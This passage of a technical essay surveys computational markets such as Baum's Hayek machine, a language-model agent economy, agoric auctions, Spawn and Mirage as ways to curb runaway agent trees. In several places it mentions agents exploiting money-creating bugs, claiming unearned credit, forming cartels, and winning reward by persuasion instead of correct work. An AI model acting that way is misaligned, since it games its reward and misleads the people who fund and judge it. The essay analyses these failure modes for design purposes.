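Miller and Drexler concede that "a productive entity may unwittingly support an unproductive process", and they expect competition to help weed this out. For example, a research program might earn 200 credits a round from satisfied users and pay 15 of them to the loop of A, B and C for a quality check that checks nothing. The loop can then run for as long as the research program does. A rival without the check could charge users 15 credits less, but this helps only if such a rival exists and somebody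 can tell that the check is worthless. That is hard to tell, because a check that passes everything gives the same results as a real check when the work has no faults. Miller and Drexler also list fraud and monopoly among the problems that no simple rule can remove, and they describe many of their points as "merely initial hypotheses to be tested".

### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

The computer scientist John Holland had already proposed the bucket brigade, a way for rules to pay each other. Simple if-then rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and the rules active at the end collect the reward for success. After many repetitions, some of the reward passes back to the rules that acted early, like buckets along a line of people at a fire.

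Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that, in practice, these systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. They blame unclear ownership. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active at the right moment, even if it makes the outcome worse. H59 profited in much the same way. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber later let the rules set their own bids and required credit to be conserved, and that Eric Baum added strict property rights.

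Baum, who worked at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, named the result the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people. Baum writes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) that the machine's prices have three effects: the price of using an agent comes to estimate the reward that will follow, the market picks the agent with the highest estimate to act next, and a newcomer can enter only if its expected value exceeds that of its direct competitors.

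In the 2000 version, an agent is a short program with some money. Before each step, every agent simulates its own actions on the current state of the world and returns a number that in effect estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that number or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and carries out its actions. It then owns the world until the next auction, so it receives any reward from the world and the next winner's bid.

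Here is a short chain in which success earns 100 credits. The first winner has no predecessor, so its bid leaves the economy.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 from the second | 30 |
| Second | 40 to the first | 70 from the third | 30 |
| Third | 70 to the second | 100 from the world | 30 |

Together the agents gain 90 credits, the 100 that came in from the world minus the 10 that went out. An agent that does nothing can't profit from this chain. To get between the second agent and the third, it would have to outbid the third, for instance with 71 credits. It would then sell the unchanged world to the third agent for 70 and lose 1 credit each time. An agent that undid some of the work would lose more, because the next bid would be lower.

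Owners can also refuse to sell. An owner who outbids everyone keeps the world at no cost, since it pays the bid to itself.

Agents in the Hayek machine create new agents as investments. At each auction, any agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that sum from its own money. In return, it receives a tenth of the copy's profits and a small fixed payment. A copy whose wealth falls below its starting sum is removed, and its remaining money goes back to its creator. This is close to an escrowed budget, except that the money comes from earnings. Each agent also pays a small tax on every instruction it executes, so idle computation costs money. Before the first reward, the starting sum is zero and agents can multiply freely. After that, there is still no quota on their number, but each new agent must be funded by its creator.

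### Towers of blocks, with and without the rules

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on Blocks World, a standard puzzle for planning programs. The puzzle has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template of n blocks, and the other three contain the same collection of colours in random order. The agents must copy the template onto the second stack, moving one block at a time, and then declare that they are done. They earn n credits for a perfect copy and nothing otherwise, so a chain of hundreds of agents may act before any of them earns a reward.

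In most of these tests, the agents could use a ready-made function that counted the correct blocks. With it, the machine learned to copy 100-block towers almost every time. Its best run, with three colours, solved almost 90 percent of the 200-block towers. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium II. Without the function, the machine still reached about 50 blocks.

The population settled at 1,000 agents or more, which divided the work without anyone assigning roles. Some agents cleared wrong blocks off the second stack. The vast majority tried different ways of adding correct ones, and the one that made the most progress usually won the auction. A few specialised in declaring the job done. Runs with ten or twenty colours needed more variety and reached up to 3,000 agents.

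No competing method got beyond 8 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic ran these comparisons themselves, so the results call for some caution. But they gave the neural network an easier version of the task, in which it didn't have to recognise a finished tower, and imperfect tuning is unlikely to explain a gap between 8 blocks and 200.

The experiments most relevant to agent trees are those in which they broke the economy's rules. In one, they weakened ownership by drawing the winner of each auction at random, with probability proportional to the bids, as other researchers had recommended. Because the highest bidder could lose, an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

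Breaking conservation was just as damaging. When new agents received money from outside the economy, the population learned to exploit the free money and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. More than once a bug in the code created money, and the agents learned to exploit that too. Mutation and selection were enough to produce this behavior, though no agent had any notion of cheating. Removing money too fast also caused problems. With a tax above about a hundred-thousandth of a credit per instruction, the population behaved almost randomly. Baum and Durdanovic describe these failures without giving scores, so the evidence on conservation is less exact than the six-block result.

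Even with sound money, the agents had limited success on some problems. On Rubik's cube the machine learned to unscramble about half the cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 problems across all runs, but at most nine in any single run.

Another version let agents write other agents and earn a share of their descendants' profits. After a week, it performed 30 to 50 percent better than a control that replaced the agent-written agents with random mutants. But the extra computation cancelled the gain, and the simpler machine did equally well.

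### An economy of language-model agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents in a run use the same model, but each has different instructions for when to bid and what to do if it wins. Payments follow Baum's rule. Agents also pay rent at intervals, and those that run out of money are removed. The system creates new agents by varying the instructions of the richest agent or trying to correct those of a failed one. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system restores the survivors' earlier balances and reruns the task, so a failing agent can't hand its last money to a partner.

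On competition mathematics, agents limited to very short outputs improved from 15.9 percent correct to an average of 43.9 percent, with 57.0 percent in the best run. A single agent on the same small model, without that limit, scored 51.9 percent. The economy did better on a task in which agents rewrote a program to cut the cost of moving data between cloud regions. It reached an average cost of 673 over three attempts of 30 rounds each, compared with 930 for an established evolutionary method that had 300 rounds.

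Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy one at a time on a set of financial research questions.

| Percent correct on financial research | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |

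The test had 20 questions, so removing the auctions lowered the average score by less than one question. Most of the benefit seems to have come from copying good agents and repairing bad ones. Both steps still rely on the money, because wealth determines which agents count as good, but the result is weak evidence for the auctions themselves.

The design also departs from Baum's in two ways. First, new agents start with money that the published algorithm doesn't deduct from anyone. Free money of this kind ruined cooperation in the Hayek machine, but it may do less harm here because the population has a maximum size and agents can't decide to create others. Second, agents don't choose their bids, so they can't bid strategically even though they can reason about mathematics and company filings. The system sets each newcomer's bid slightly above its highest competitor's and then freezes it, which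 guarantees the newcomer at least one trial. Qi and colleagues tried letting the language model set the bids, but this worked less well.

### Agents that can reason about the rules

The argument for a conserved currency applies unchanged to such agents because it relies only on addition. Qi and colleagues derive the same result for cartels, in which payments among members cancel and only outside income counts. However clever its members are, a group can't spend more than it started with and took in, provided they can't alter the ledger. That condition needs more care with language models than it did with Baum's agents. H59 and the Hayek machine's bugs show that blind search can find a flaw in the accounting, and an agent that can read the payment code can find one much more easily.

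The argument that the market will select useful agents carries over less well. Qi and colleagues prove that a cartel dies out if every surviving part of it loses money to the outside world, but a cartel that breaks even can persist or form a monopoly. Their proof for individual malicious agents also assumes that an agent's payoffs follow a stable pattern. Language-model agents can change their strategy after thinking over earlier rounds. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes collusion as a recurring concern in the research.

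A cartel could profit in the three-agent chain. The second agent paid 40 credits, expecting to sell its work for 70. If all the agents able to finish the job agree to bid no more than 5, the second agent loses 35 credits and the cartel's winner makes 95. No money is created and the cartel stays solvent, while the agent that did honest work heads for bankruptcy. In the Hayek machine, a mutant could break the cartel by bidding 6, but a newcomer that can reason might work out that it would earn more by joining.

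Much also depends on how rewards from outside the market are decided. In Blocks World the test is exact, so an agent can't use persuasion to earn a reward for an incorrect tower. If a person or another model judges a written report, an agent can earn money by being persuasive as well as by being right. Outside income is then weaker evidence that the work had value, and a persuasive agent can remain solvent without contributing anything.

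Bankruptcy also takes time. The Hayek machine trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles, so losses had time to add up. An agent tree started for a single job may finish before any of its members goes bankrupt. A parasite whose starting budget covers the whole job never needs to earn anything, so in a tree like that the size of the starting budget limits waste more than competition does.

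## The agoric proposals and Spawn: auctions for processor time

Miller and Drexler proposed a conserved currency as a remedy for EURISKO's parasites, but it only works if processes need it to buy something. In the same 1988 volume, they published two companion papers on how programs could trade processor time and storage. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) makes the general case for what they call agoric systems, after the agora, the Greek marketplace. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) works out the auctions and rents.

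The traders in an agoric system are objects, which are programs that keep their own data and deal with other programs only through messages. An object can be as small as a lookup table or as large as a database. Every processor and every block of storage has an owner, who charges objects for its use, and the objects pass these costs on to whoever they serve. Suppose a user asks one program for a report, and that program asks another for a chart. The chart program pays 4 credits for processor time and charges 5, which leaves a royalty of 1 for its author. The report program pays 5 for the chart and 3 for its own processor time, and charges the user 8.

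If the user also owns the machine, 7 of the 8 credits come back to them. The currency then circulates, and its only use is to show what each part of the job costs. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to pay each other, and did not want to return to the days when people begged for computer time by the dollar.

### The processor as a commons

Round-robin scheduling has no owners in this sense. A process's share depends only on how many processes exist. If two are running, each gets 1/2 of the processor. If one of them starts nine children, eleven are running, and the other process's share falls to 1/11. Miller and Drexler call a processor shared in this way a commons, after the village pasture that is overgrazed because everyone may use it.

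The second process can respond by starting nine children of its own. Each family then gets half the machine again, less the extra time spent switching among the twenty processes. A family of n processes competing with m others gets n/(n + m) of the time, so adding a child always increases its share, and removing one always reduces it unless the other family shrinks too. A parent that splits its work into nine parts just to finish sooner still takes time from its neighbour. Several agent trees that share one rate-limited account with a model provider can have the same problem, because the tree with the most agents sends the most calls.

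### The escalator auction

The obvious alternative, selling each slice of processor time to the highest bidder, is difficult because a process can't do anything, including bid, unless it is running. With open bidding, processes would need the processor in order to compete for it. Sealed bids avoid this, because a process can leave a bid and go to sleep. But if the price stays above that bid, the process never runs, so it never learns that it should have bid more. Drexler and Miller compare this to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

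Their solution is to raise bids automatically. They picture an auction house full of escalators that carry bids upward, each moving at its own speed.

1. A process that wants to run leaves an initial bid, a choice of escalator and access to an expense account, and goes to sleep. The auction house immediately withdraws the most that handling this bid could cost.
2. While the process sleeps, its bid rises. At any moment it equals the initial bid plus the escalator's rate multiplied by the time waited.
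3. At the start of each time slice, the house runs the process with the highest bid and charges it the second-highest bid.
4. If the highest bidder's account can't cover its own bid, the house doesn't run it. It enters a fixed bid for that process instead, equal to whatever the account still holds.

Charging the winner the second-highest bid removes the reason to predict what others will offer. A process that values a slice at 10 credits can bid 10, and if the next bid is 6, it pays 6. If winners paid their own bids, the process would waste effort estimating the next bid so that it could bid slightly more than 6.

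In an example with three processes, A's bid starts at 6 credits and rises by 1 per slice, B's starts at 0 and rises by 4, and C's stays at 5. A and B bid again as soon as they have run.

| Slice | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | A | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | A | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | B | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | A | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | A | 5 |
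| 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | B | 6 |

B gets every third slice. With a fixed bid of 4, it would never have run. C doesn't run, but that may suit its owner, since a fixed bid is meant for work that is worth doing only when processor time is cheap.

Suppose handling a bid can cost up to 1 credit. B then pays 1 on entering and 6 on winning, while C pays 1 and gets nothing. Without this charge, a process in a runaway tree could flood the auction with thousands of losing bids for free. If B had only 3 credits when its bid reached 8, the house would enter a fixed bid of 3, which can't win while A and C keep bidding more.

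Another rule caps initial bids. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past this cap, no new bid can get ahead of it. Only the bids already above it will be served first, so the process eventually runs, however many children a rival starts.

The simplest strategy for a process is to bid zero on the fastest escalator every time. Drexler and Miller suggest it as the default and point out that if every process follows it, the auction turns back into round robin. The processes still pay for their turns. If 100 of them use the default and each bid rises by 1 credit per slice, then by Drexler and Miller's formula the price settles near the sum of the rates, about 100 credits. Each process runs once in 100 slices, so it spends about 1 credit per slice on average.

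If one process starts 900 children that do the same, the price rises to about 1,000 credits. The family gets 90 percent of the machine and spends about 900 credits per slice. The other 99 processes spend what they did before and together get a tenth of the time. They can defend themselves by raising their initial bids, which round robin doesn't allow, but this costs them credits. The takeover ends when the family's account runs out, which takes about 1,100 slices if it starts with a million credits.

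### Expense accounts

When one object asks another for a service, the request includes access to the first object's expense account, and the second object charges its work to that account. This closes the gap that shared services left in KeyKOS.

By default, a called object has access to the whole account, and so does any object it calls in turn. In an agent tree, this amounts to one hard cap shared by every agent, with no protection against a looping child. Drexler and Miller also describe a safer arrangement, in which the caller puts a limited sum in a new account and passes that account to the called object. This is an escrow, and they note its usual drawback, that a limit set too low cuts off valid work. An object with a known minimum requirement can secure that amount by moving it into its own account before it starts.

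### Rent for storage

Most systems recover abandoned storage by garbage collection, finding the objects that no active program refers to and freeing their space. Drexler and Miller's scheme charges rent instead. Landlords own the storage and rent it out by auction, at the highest bid that failed to get space. Tenants pay in advance and leave a deposit to cover the cost of clearing up after them. A landlord evicts any object that can't pay.

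An object that others use often can pay its rent from its fees. An object that is valuable but almost never used, such as Drexler and Miller's example of a set of plans for the next asteroid impact, charges a retainer to its clients, the objects that keep a reference to it. Suppose each object's rent is 2 credits per period, and a user's program refers to object A, which refers to object B. B charges A a retainer of 2 credits, and A charges the program 4 to cover that retainer and its own rent. When the program drops its reference to A, both objects lose their income and the landlord soon evicts them.

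Suppose three objects, each on a different company's machine, refer only to each other in a loop. They are garbage, but each still has a reference pointing to it. One way to expose the loop is to move all three onto one machine, but companies that don't trust each other may refuse. With rent, nobody has to detect the loop. Whatever retainers the objects pay each other, together they pay landlords 6 credits per period and earn nothing from outside, so a loop with 60 credits is gone after ten periods.

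The arithmetic that bankrupted the ring of three heuristics applies here to space. Again, it works only if the loop has to pay from its own money. The duplicate servers in the DN42 case were garbage too, and AWS charged rent for them, but the operator's credit card kept paying, so none of the servers could go broke.

Eviction can also remove an object that somebody needs. An object that can't pay its rent alerts its clients, which alert their own clients until the alert reaches one with money. The more clients the alert must pass through, the longer this takes, and the landlord may evict the object first. Drexler and Miller call this delay the greatest problem with the method. Their appendix includes code for the alerts, which they note they had not run.

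Larger cash reserves would make alerts rarer, but the margins added to build them compound. If every object requests 10 percent more from its clients than it expects to need, each request becomes an expense for the next object, which adds another 10 percent. Around a loop of three objects, the requests grow by a third on every lap (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), without limit. An agent tree has no loops, so the compounding stops at the root, but if agents on four levels each add a margin of 20 percent, the root still sets aside about twice what the work needs.

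### Free riders

When several clients keep a reference to the same object, each would prefer the others to pay the retainer. A client that pays while its competitors don't has higher costs and loses business to them. Splitting the retainer equally doesn't help, because several clients can use one middleman and pay a single share between them.

Drexler and Miller address this problem by making the retainer an investment. The object adds a surcharge to every use and pays the proceeds as dividends to the clients that covered its upkeep, in proportion to what each paid. Suppose upkeep costs 12 credits, one client pays all of it, and six uses are expected. The surcharge is then 2 credits per use. If the paying client uses the object twice and a free rider uses it four times, the surcharges raise 12 credits, which all go to the paying client. That client has paid 12 in upkeep and 4 in surcharges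 and received 12, so its net cost is 4. The free rider has paid 8, so each ends up paying 2 credits per use.

This relies on a good forecast. If there are only three uses, one by the paying client and two by the free rider, the dividends come to 6 credits, and the paying client has spent 8 on a single use. Clients have the most information about their future needs, but they may have reasons to misreport them. If they share the upkeep equally, a heavy user gains by exaggerating its future use, which lowers the surcharge, and a light user gains by understating its own, which raises the dividends.

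Drexler and Miller designed their formula so that a client does best by reporting honestly if the others do. A client can still profit by adjusting its own report if it has information about the direction of the others' errors. The object that keeps the accounts also has a direct incentive to embezzle. To address this, they suggest standard accounting components that objects trust from the start, so the market again depends on fixed, protected code.

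Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that free riding can arise even in systems designed with a single overall goal, because each program has limited information. In a tree where every agent works toward the same goal, for example, an agent with no information about how much its siblings need a shared index has little reason to spend its own budget on maintaining it.

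### A runaway tree with money

Agoric markets eliminate unfunded processes, but someone is usually paying for a runaway agent tree. Drexler and Miller call an object well-funded if it has immediate access to ample money for all the computations it spawns. Such an object typically represents a human user. As long as it stays solvent, the system guarantees that its processes will run and its data will stay in storage.

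The agoric proposals guarantee processor time to well-funded programs so that ordinary programs can work without having to bargain. For the same reason, their default strategies "must pursue their goals regardless of cost". But a program stuck in a loop benefits from the guarantee as much as a useful job does. The agent that spent $50,000 on a corrupted ledger entry had access to its company's money, so an agoric system would have treated it as well-funded and guaranteed it the processor.

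Rising prices would not reliably have stopped it either. On a single machine, a growing tree drives up the price it pays. But in an open system, high prices lead owners to add processors, and Drexler and Miller rely on this to keep prices within bounds. A tree that rents from a large cloud provider hardly affects the price. At 10 cents per call, $100 buys 1,000 calls, whether one agent makes them all or 500 agents make two each.

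The real limit on the tree is therefore the sum in its account, which somebody outside the market has to choose. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* similarly proposes that programs moving between other people's computers pay their hosts in a scarce currency, so that their limited funds cap the damage from an attempt to overload a machine.

Running low on funds can also give an object a reason to take risks. In one of Drexler and Miller's examples, an object with $50 receives a demand for $100. It could alert its ten clients, at $1 per message, and pay, for a total cost of $110. If it first bets the $50 at even odds, its expected cost is only $105, because half the time it wins and does not need to send the alerts. They expect market forces to favour objects that gamble like this. Similarly, an agent near the end of its budget might try a long shot when it should stop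 and return what is left.

### When a market costs more than it saves

Bidding and bookkeeping use resources too. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because people inside them can work together without negotiating and invoicing every small task. Miller and Drexler apply his argument to software objects, which they expect to form firms as well, creating "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

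Drexler and Miller think the escalator auction has low enough overhead for whole tasks but not for the many small threads within a task. For those threads, they suggest charging at random moments. If the system checks once every 1,000 slices on average, it charges the running thread for 1,000 slices at each check. A thread that uses 5 percent of the time is running at 5 percent of the checks, so over a long run it pays the right amount. Their storage markets have considerably more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, and they would not use them for the smallest blocks of memory.

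In general, they expect such markets to be least useful for objects that are small, simple, short-lived and mutually trusting. Subagents aren't small, since a single model call takes far more computation than the bookkeeping for a bid, but many run for only a few minutes, and all those in one tree work for the same owner. The case for a market is therefore stronger between trees with different owners than within one tree.

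### Spawn

In 1988, Miller and Drexler could cite no existing agoric system. They attributed this partly to overhead and partly to the lack of an urgent need. A group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where Miller also worked, then built a system that let programs rent idle workstations across a network. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) call it the first implementation of a distributed computational economy.

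Each idle workstation in Spawn auctions the next slice of its time. Slices lasted 60 seconds in most of the experiments on real machines. Bids are sealed, and the winner pays the second-highest bid for exclusive use of the machine. When the slice ends, the winner may stay if it can pay the going price. Spawn allows this because it can't move a process to another machine or restart one that it has stopped. Spawn kills any process that uses more time than it bought.

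An application in Spawn is a tree of tasks. The root runs on the user's workstation and receives a steady income, paid in small amounts every few seconds. Each task has a manager that divides the incoming money among its children and may keep some in reserve. A manager can choose any proportions, but it can't create or destroy money, so a deeper tree has more bidders sharing the same income. For example, if the root receives 6 cents a second and every manager splits its income equally between two children, each task gets 3 cents a second at the first level, 1.5 at the second and 0.75 at the third.

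The size of the tree therefore depends on the price of machine time. At 1 cent per second per machine, an income of 6 cents per second pays for six machines. If other users push the price up to 2 cents, the same income pays for three. The other tasks can't pay to extend their time, so the tree shrinks without anyone intervening.

Money doesn't limit a tree of tasks that has no competitors. A manager can mark other tasks from its own application as friendly, and the auctions then ignore them when setting the price. If no other application bids, the price is zero. In the first experiment, a single application quickly spread to every machine in an otherwise idle network. Spawn was designed to use idle machines this way, but an application stuck in a loop could have spread just as far.

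All the experiments used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an average from many independent random trials and are therefore easy to split up. On one to nine machines, Spawn ran at 89.7 percent of the speed the machines would have reached running the trials separately. With 120-second slices, the overhead fell from 10.3 to 7.6 percent.

Waldspurger and colleagues then tested whether applications received time in proportion to their funding. Two runs, on simulated networks of 36 and 64 machines, gave these shares.

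| Application | Share of funding (36 machines) | Share of time (36 machines) | Share of funding (64 machines) | Share of time (64 machines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 62.5% | 68.1% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Middle | 31.3% | 26.3% | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| Poorest | 6.3% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 17.5% |

Prices on the real machines were close to what a simple calculation predicts. When three applications with a combined income of 6 cents a second competed for six machines, the price should have been 1 cent per second for each machine. It averaged 0.98 cents, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In another run, a new application doubled the total income, and within a few auctions the price doubled from 0.33 to 0.67 cents. The earlier applications could then afford only half as many machines.

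The market was slower to respond than a priority system would have been. In one run, an urgent application funded at 7 cents a second joined two others funded at 1 and 2 cents a second. It waited 155 seconds for its first machine and then took about 60 percent of the network's resources, somewhat below its 70 percent share of the funding. Its funding stopped at 1,400 seconds, but it kept using machines until about 1,600, presumably because its tasks had savings and had already bought some slices. An owner who cuts off the money at the root of a runaway process tree can expect a similar delay. To stop the tree at once, the owner also has to kill the processes or freeze the money they already hold.

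Spawn had no protection against forged currency or cheating, and applications had to recover on their own if a machine failed or their money ran out. Some users could earn money by selling time on their workstations, but administrators negotiated each user's overall funding, so the most important budgets came from outside the market.

The experiments also don't test how well Spawn handles parasites, because every trial in a Monte Carlo simulation contributes to the result. Waldspurger and colleagues suggest that managers could fund their children according to progress, much as EURISKO gave priority to promising heuristics, but their own managers either funded all children equally or favoured the two most cost-effective ones. A manager that pays for progress has to measure each child's progress. If it relies on the children's own reports, a child can claim credit it hasn't earned, as H59 did.

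### Unstable prices

Although the averages in Spawn were steady, prices in individual auctions varied considerably. Waldspurger and colleagues examined a repeated auction in which bids rose steadily, as in the agoric escalator design, and three bidders had incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per auction. The price averaged $6, the sum of the three incomes, but repeatedly swung between $3 and $8. An agent with $24 could buy eight slices at the lowest price but only three at the highest, so its chance of finishing a job would depend partly on when it bid.

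They concluded that a processor could skip the auction and divide its time in proportion to the bidders' incomes. This gives the same shares on average and a stable price. Lottery scheduling followed two years later and works on the same principle, but it does not limit total use as money does.

Old information can cause larger swings. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, who both worked on Spawn, published a model in 1988 of programs that choose between resources using outdated reports of how busy each one is. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write it for two resources as

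df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

where f is the fraction of programs using the first resource and α is the rate at which each program reconsiders its choice. ρ is the probability that a program picks the first resource when it reconsiders, and it depends on how busy the resources were a time τ ago.

Suppose the resources are two identical machines that slow down as more programs use them, and every program picks the machine that looked less busy in the latest report. If the reports are always current, the programs settle into an even split. With a delay, they keep moving to the first machine for a time τ after it has become the busier one. The fraction on that machine then peaks at

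1 − ½e^(−ατ)

before the programs start moving back. If each program reconsiders once a minute on average and the reports are one minute old, the fraction swings between 18 and 82 percent. With reports only six seconds old, it stays between 45 and 55 percent. Under other assumptions about how performance changes with load, the swings can become chaotic and never settle into a regular pattern. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) recounts that simulations published in 1989 agreed with the equation.

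Programs that all react in the same way make these swings worse. Waldspurger and colleagues point out that people differ greatly in their opinions and how they make decisions, which may keep human markets steadier than markets of similar programs. Agent trees are at risk because agents that run the same model with similar instructions are likely to react to the same price report by moving to the same provider.

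Hogg and Huberman's *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) proposes a remedy that also relies on diversity. It rewards effective strategies by increasing the number of programs that follow them, while the others decline. The strategies can differ, for example, in the age of the information they use. The rewards turn a nearly uniform population into a mixed one, and the swings die down.

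Youssefmir and Huberman later simulated 5,000 programs that could switch among 100 strategies, and found that long stable periods alternated with sudden bursts of instability. Many different mixtures of strategies produce the same stable division of resources, so the mixture drifts at random while the system is stable. Occasionally it reaches a mixture that can't keep the system stable, and the swings return until the rewards restore a better one. When programs switched strategies more often, the bursts were shorter but more frequent. A brief test of such a market could easily fall entirely within a stable period and miss the bursts.

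## Mirage and Google's clusters: what human bidders did with compute markets

People were bidding for computer time twenty years before the agoric proposals. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard's shared PDP-1. Users bid in an artificial currency, and those with more important projects received more of it. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, call it the earliest such market they know of.

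Interest in pricing computer time soon faded. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, explain that a single organisation usually controlled the machine and its users mostly cooperated, so complicated pricing brought little benefit. Several of these researchers were already running a market for competing users when they wrote the paper.

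### Mirage

Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley had 148 small wireless sensors, called motes, mounted in its ceiling. Research groups from several institutions used them for experiments. Most groups wanted many motes at once, often in the days before the same conference deadlines. Starting in December 2004, an auction called Mirage allocated the motes.

A user could, for example, bid 99 credits for any 64 motes of a certain type for four consecutive hours at some point in the next day. This bid is combinatorial, meaning that the user gets the whole bundle or nothing, since eight motes are little use in a test that needs 64. Every hour, Mirage divided the price of each bid by the number of node-hours requested (motes multiplied by hours). It then went through the bids from the highest price per node-hour to the lowest, accepting each one that still fitted. Winners paid what they had bid.

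The credits had no use outside Mirage. An administrator gave most accounts a baseline of 1,000 credits and two accounts inside Intel 2,000. After each auction, Mirage shared the winners' payments among all accounts in proportion to their baselines. With 16 accounts at 1,000 and two at 2,000, an ordinary account that paid 1,000 credits would immediately get 50 back, and each of the other ordinary accounts would also get 50. Projects that stayed away in busy periods therefore gained credits at the expense of those that bid heavily.

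A savings tax kept idle projects from piling up credits. Every four hours it took 5 percent of an account's savings above the baseline and shared the proceeds among all accounts. At that rate, the excess halves in a little over two days, and about 12 percent of it remains after a week. An empty account recovered half its balance within a few days and all of it within a week, so the credits rationed the motes without capping a project's total use.

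*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) covers Mirage's first four months. Mirage allocated 312,148 node-hours to 11 projects, about 73 percent of what the motes could supply. Bids per node-hour varied by more than four orders of magnitude, and prices rose exponentially before deadlines. A first-come queue would have ignored these differences, but nobody knows how much better Mirage did than a queue. AuYoung and colleagues point out that they couldn't replay the bids under another rule, because users would have made different requests.

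### Four ways to game the auction

Ng and colleagues knew from the start that users could gain by misstating how much they valued the motes, but they launched Mirage anyway, partly to see what users would do.

In the first version, everyone could see all outstanding bids. A user with no competition would often bid just 1 or 2 credits, which did no harm if nobody else bid. But if a rival then bid 10, a user whose experiment was worth 500 credits had to come back and raise the bid before the auction closed. In theory, users would keep revising their bids until the one with the most valuable work won. In practice, they bid once and perhaps revised that bid once, so the motes could go to less important work.

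Ng and colleagues count the low bids and the revisions as two separate strategies. Starting on 29 March 2005, they hid the bids, which greatly reduced both. Winners still paid what they bid, so a user who could guess the competing bids still gained by bidding low. The escalator auction avoids this by charging the second-highest bid. Doing the same for bundles requires finding the best combination of bids and then calculating each winner's payment, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

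The third exploit came from the rule on booking ahead. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours in advance, in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hours. Near a deadline, all 72 hours sold out, and one new hour became available at the far end each hour. A user who wanted 32 hours had to wait for 32 new hours to accumulate, so another user could ask for 16 and take them after 16 hours, however low the bid. Others then asked for even less, until winning bids were down to two hours and long experiments couldn't get any time.

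The repair extended the window to 104 hours and required every booking to start within the first 72, so each new starting time had room for a booking of up to 32 hours. Short and long bids then became eligible at the same moment and competed on value, which eliminated the exploit.

Within days, a user found another one, which Ng and colleagues call the auction sandwich attack. Mirage accepted bids one at a time, in order of value per node-hour, and let users place several at once. Before a deadline, nearly everyone wanted all 97 motes of the more popular type. These are the bids from one morning in April 2005.

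| Bidder | Motes | Hours | Bid in credits | Credits per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| Attacker | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Attacker | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Attacker | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The attacker's bid for 40 motes came first, and the rival's bid for all 97 no longer fitted. Nobody else wanted a small number of motes, so the attacker got the other 57 for 6 credits. Altogether, the attacker paid 136 credits for 388 node-hours, or 0.35 each, and beat a rival who had offered 0.51. (Ng and colleagues print the rival's figure as 0.0512, but 1,590 divided by 3,104 node-hours is 0.51.)

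They had not yet fixed this weakness when they published. Their proposals included allowing each user only one outstanding bid, and considering a user's overlapping bids from the lowest value upward, so that the lowest-valued part of a split bid would be considered first. They also planned to run the one-at-a-time rule alongside software that compared whole combinations of bids, and to use the better result at each auction. A limit of one bid per user works only if nobody can bid under several names. For an agent tree, the limit would have to cover the whole tree, or a parent could place extra bids through its children.

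### Google's auctions for cluster space

Google ran a larger experiment around the time of the last reports on Mirage. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009, reposted in 2025) describes six auctions over several months. Google had clusters, or large groups of machines, at sites around the world. Some were crowded while others were partly idle. Central planners knew too little about each team's software to tell which teams could easily move.

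Google gave engineering teams budget dollars to buy long-term quotas of processing, memory and disk in particular clusters. Teams could also sell quota they held. A bid listed one or more bundles that would suit the team equally well, and the most the team would pay for any one of them.

Google set each resource's reserve price by multiplying its real cost by a weight that rose with use. The weight was above 1 in overused clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. It rose most steeply near full use, because moving a team from a cluster that is 99 percent full to one that is 80 percent full helps much more than moving it from 40 to 15 percent.

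The prices then went through a clock auction, which a program simulated on the teams' behalf:

1. Prices start at the reserve.
2. For each team, the program picks the cheapest acceptable bundle, or nothing if even that exceeds the team's limit.
3. Where demand exceeds supply, the price rises a little.
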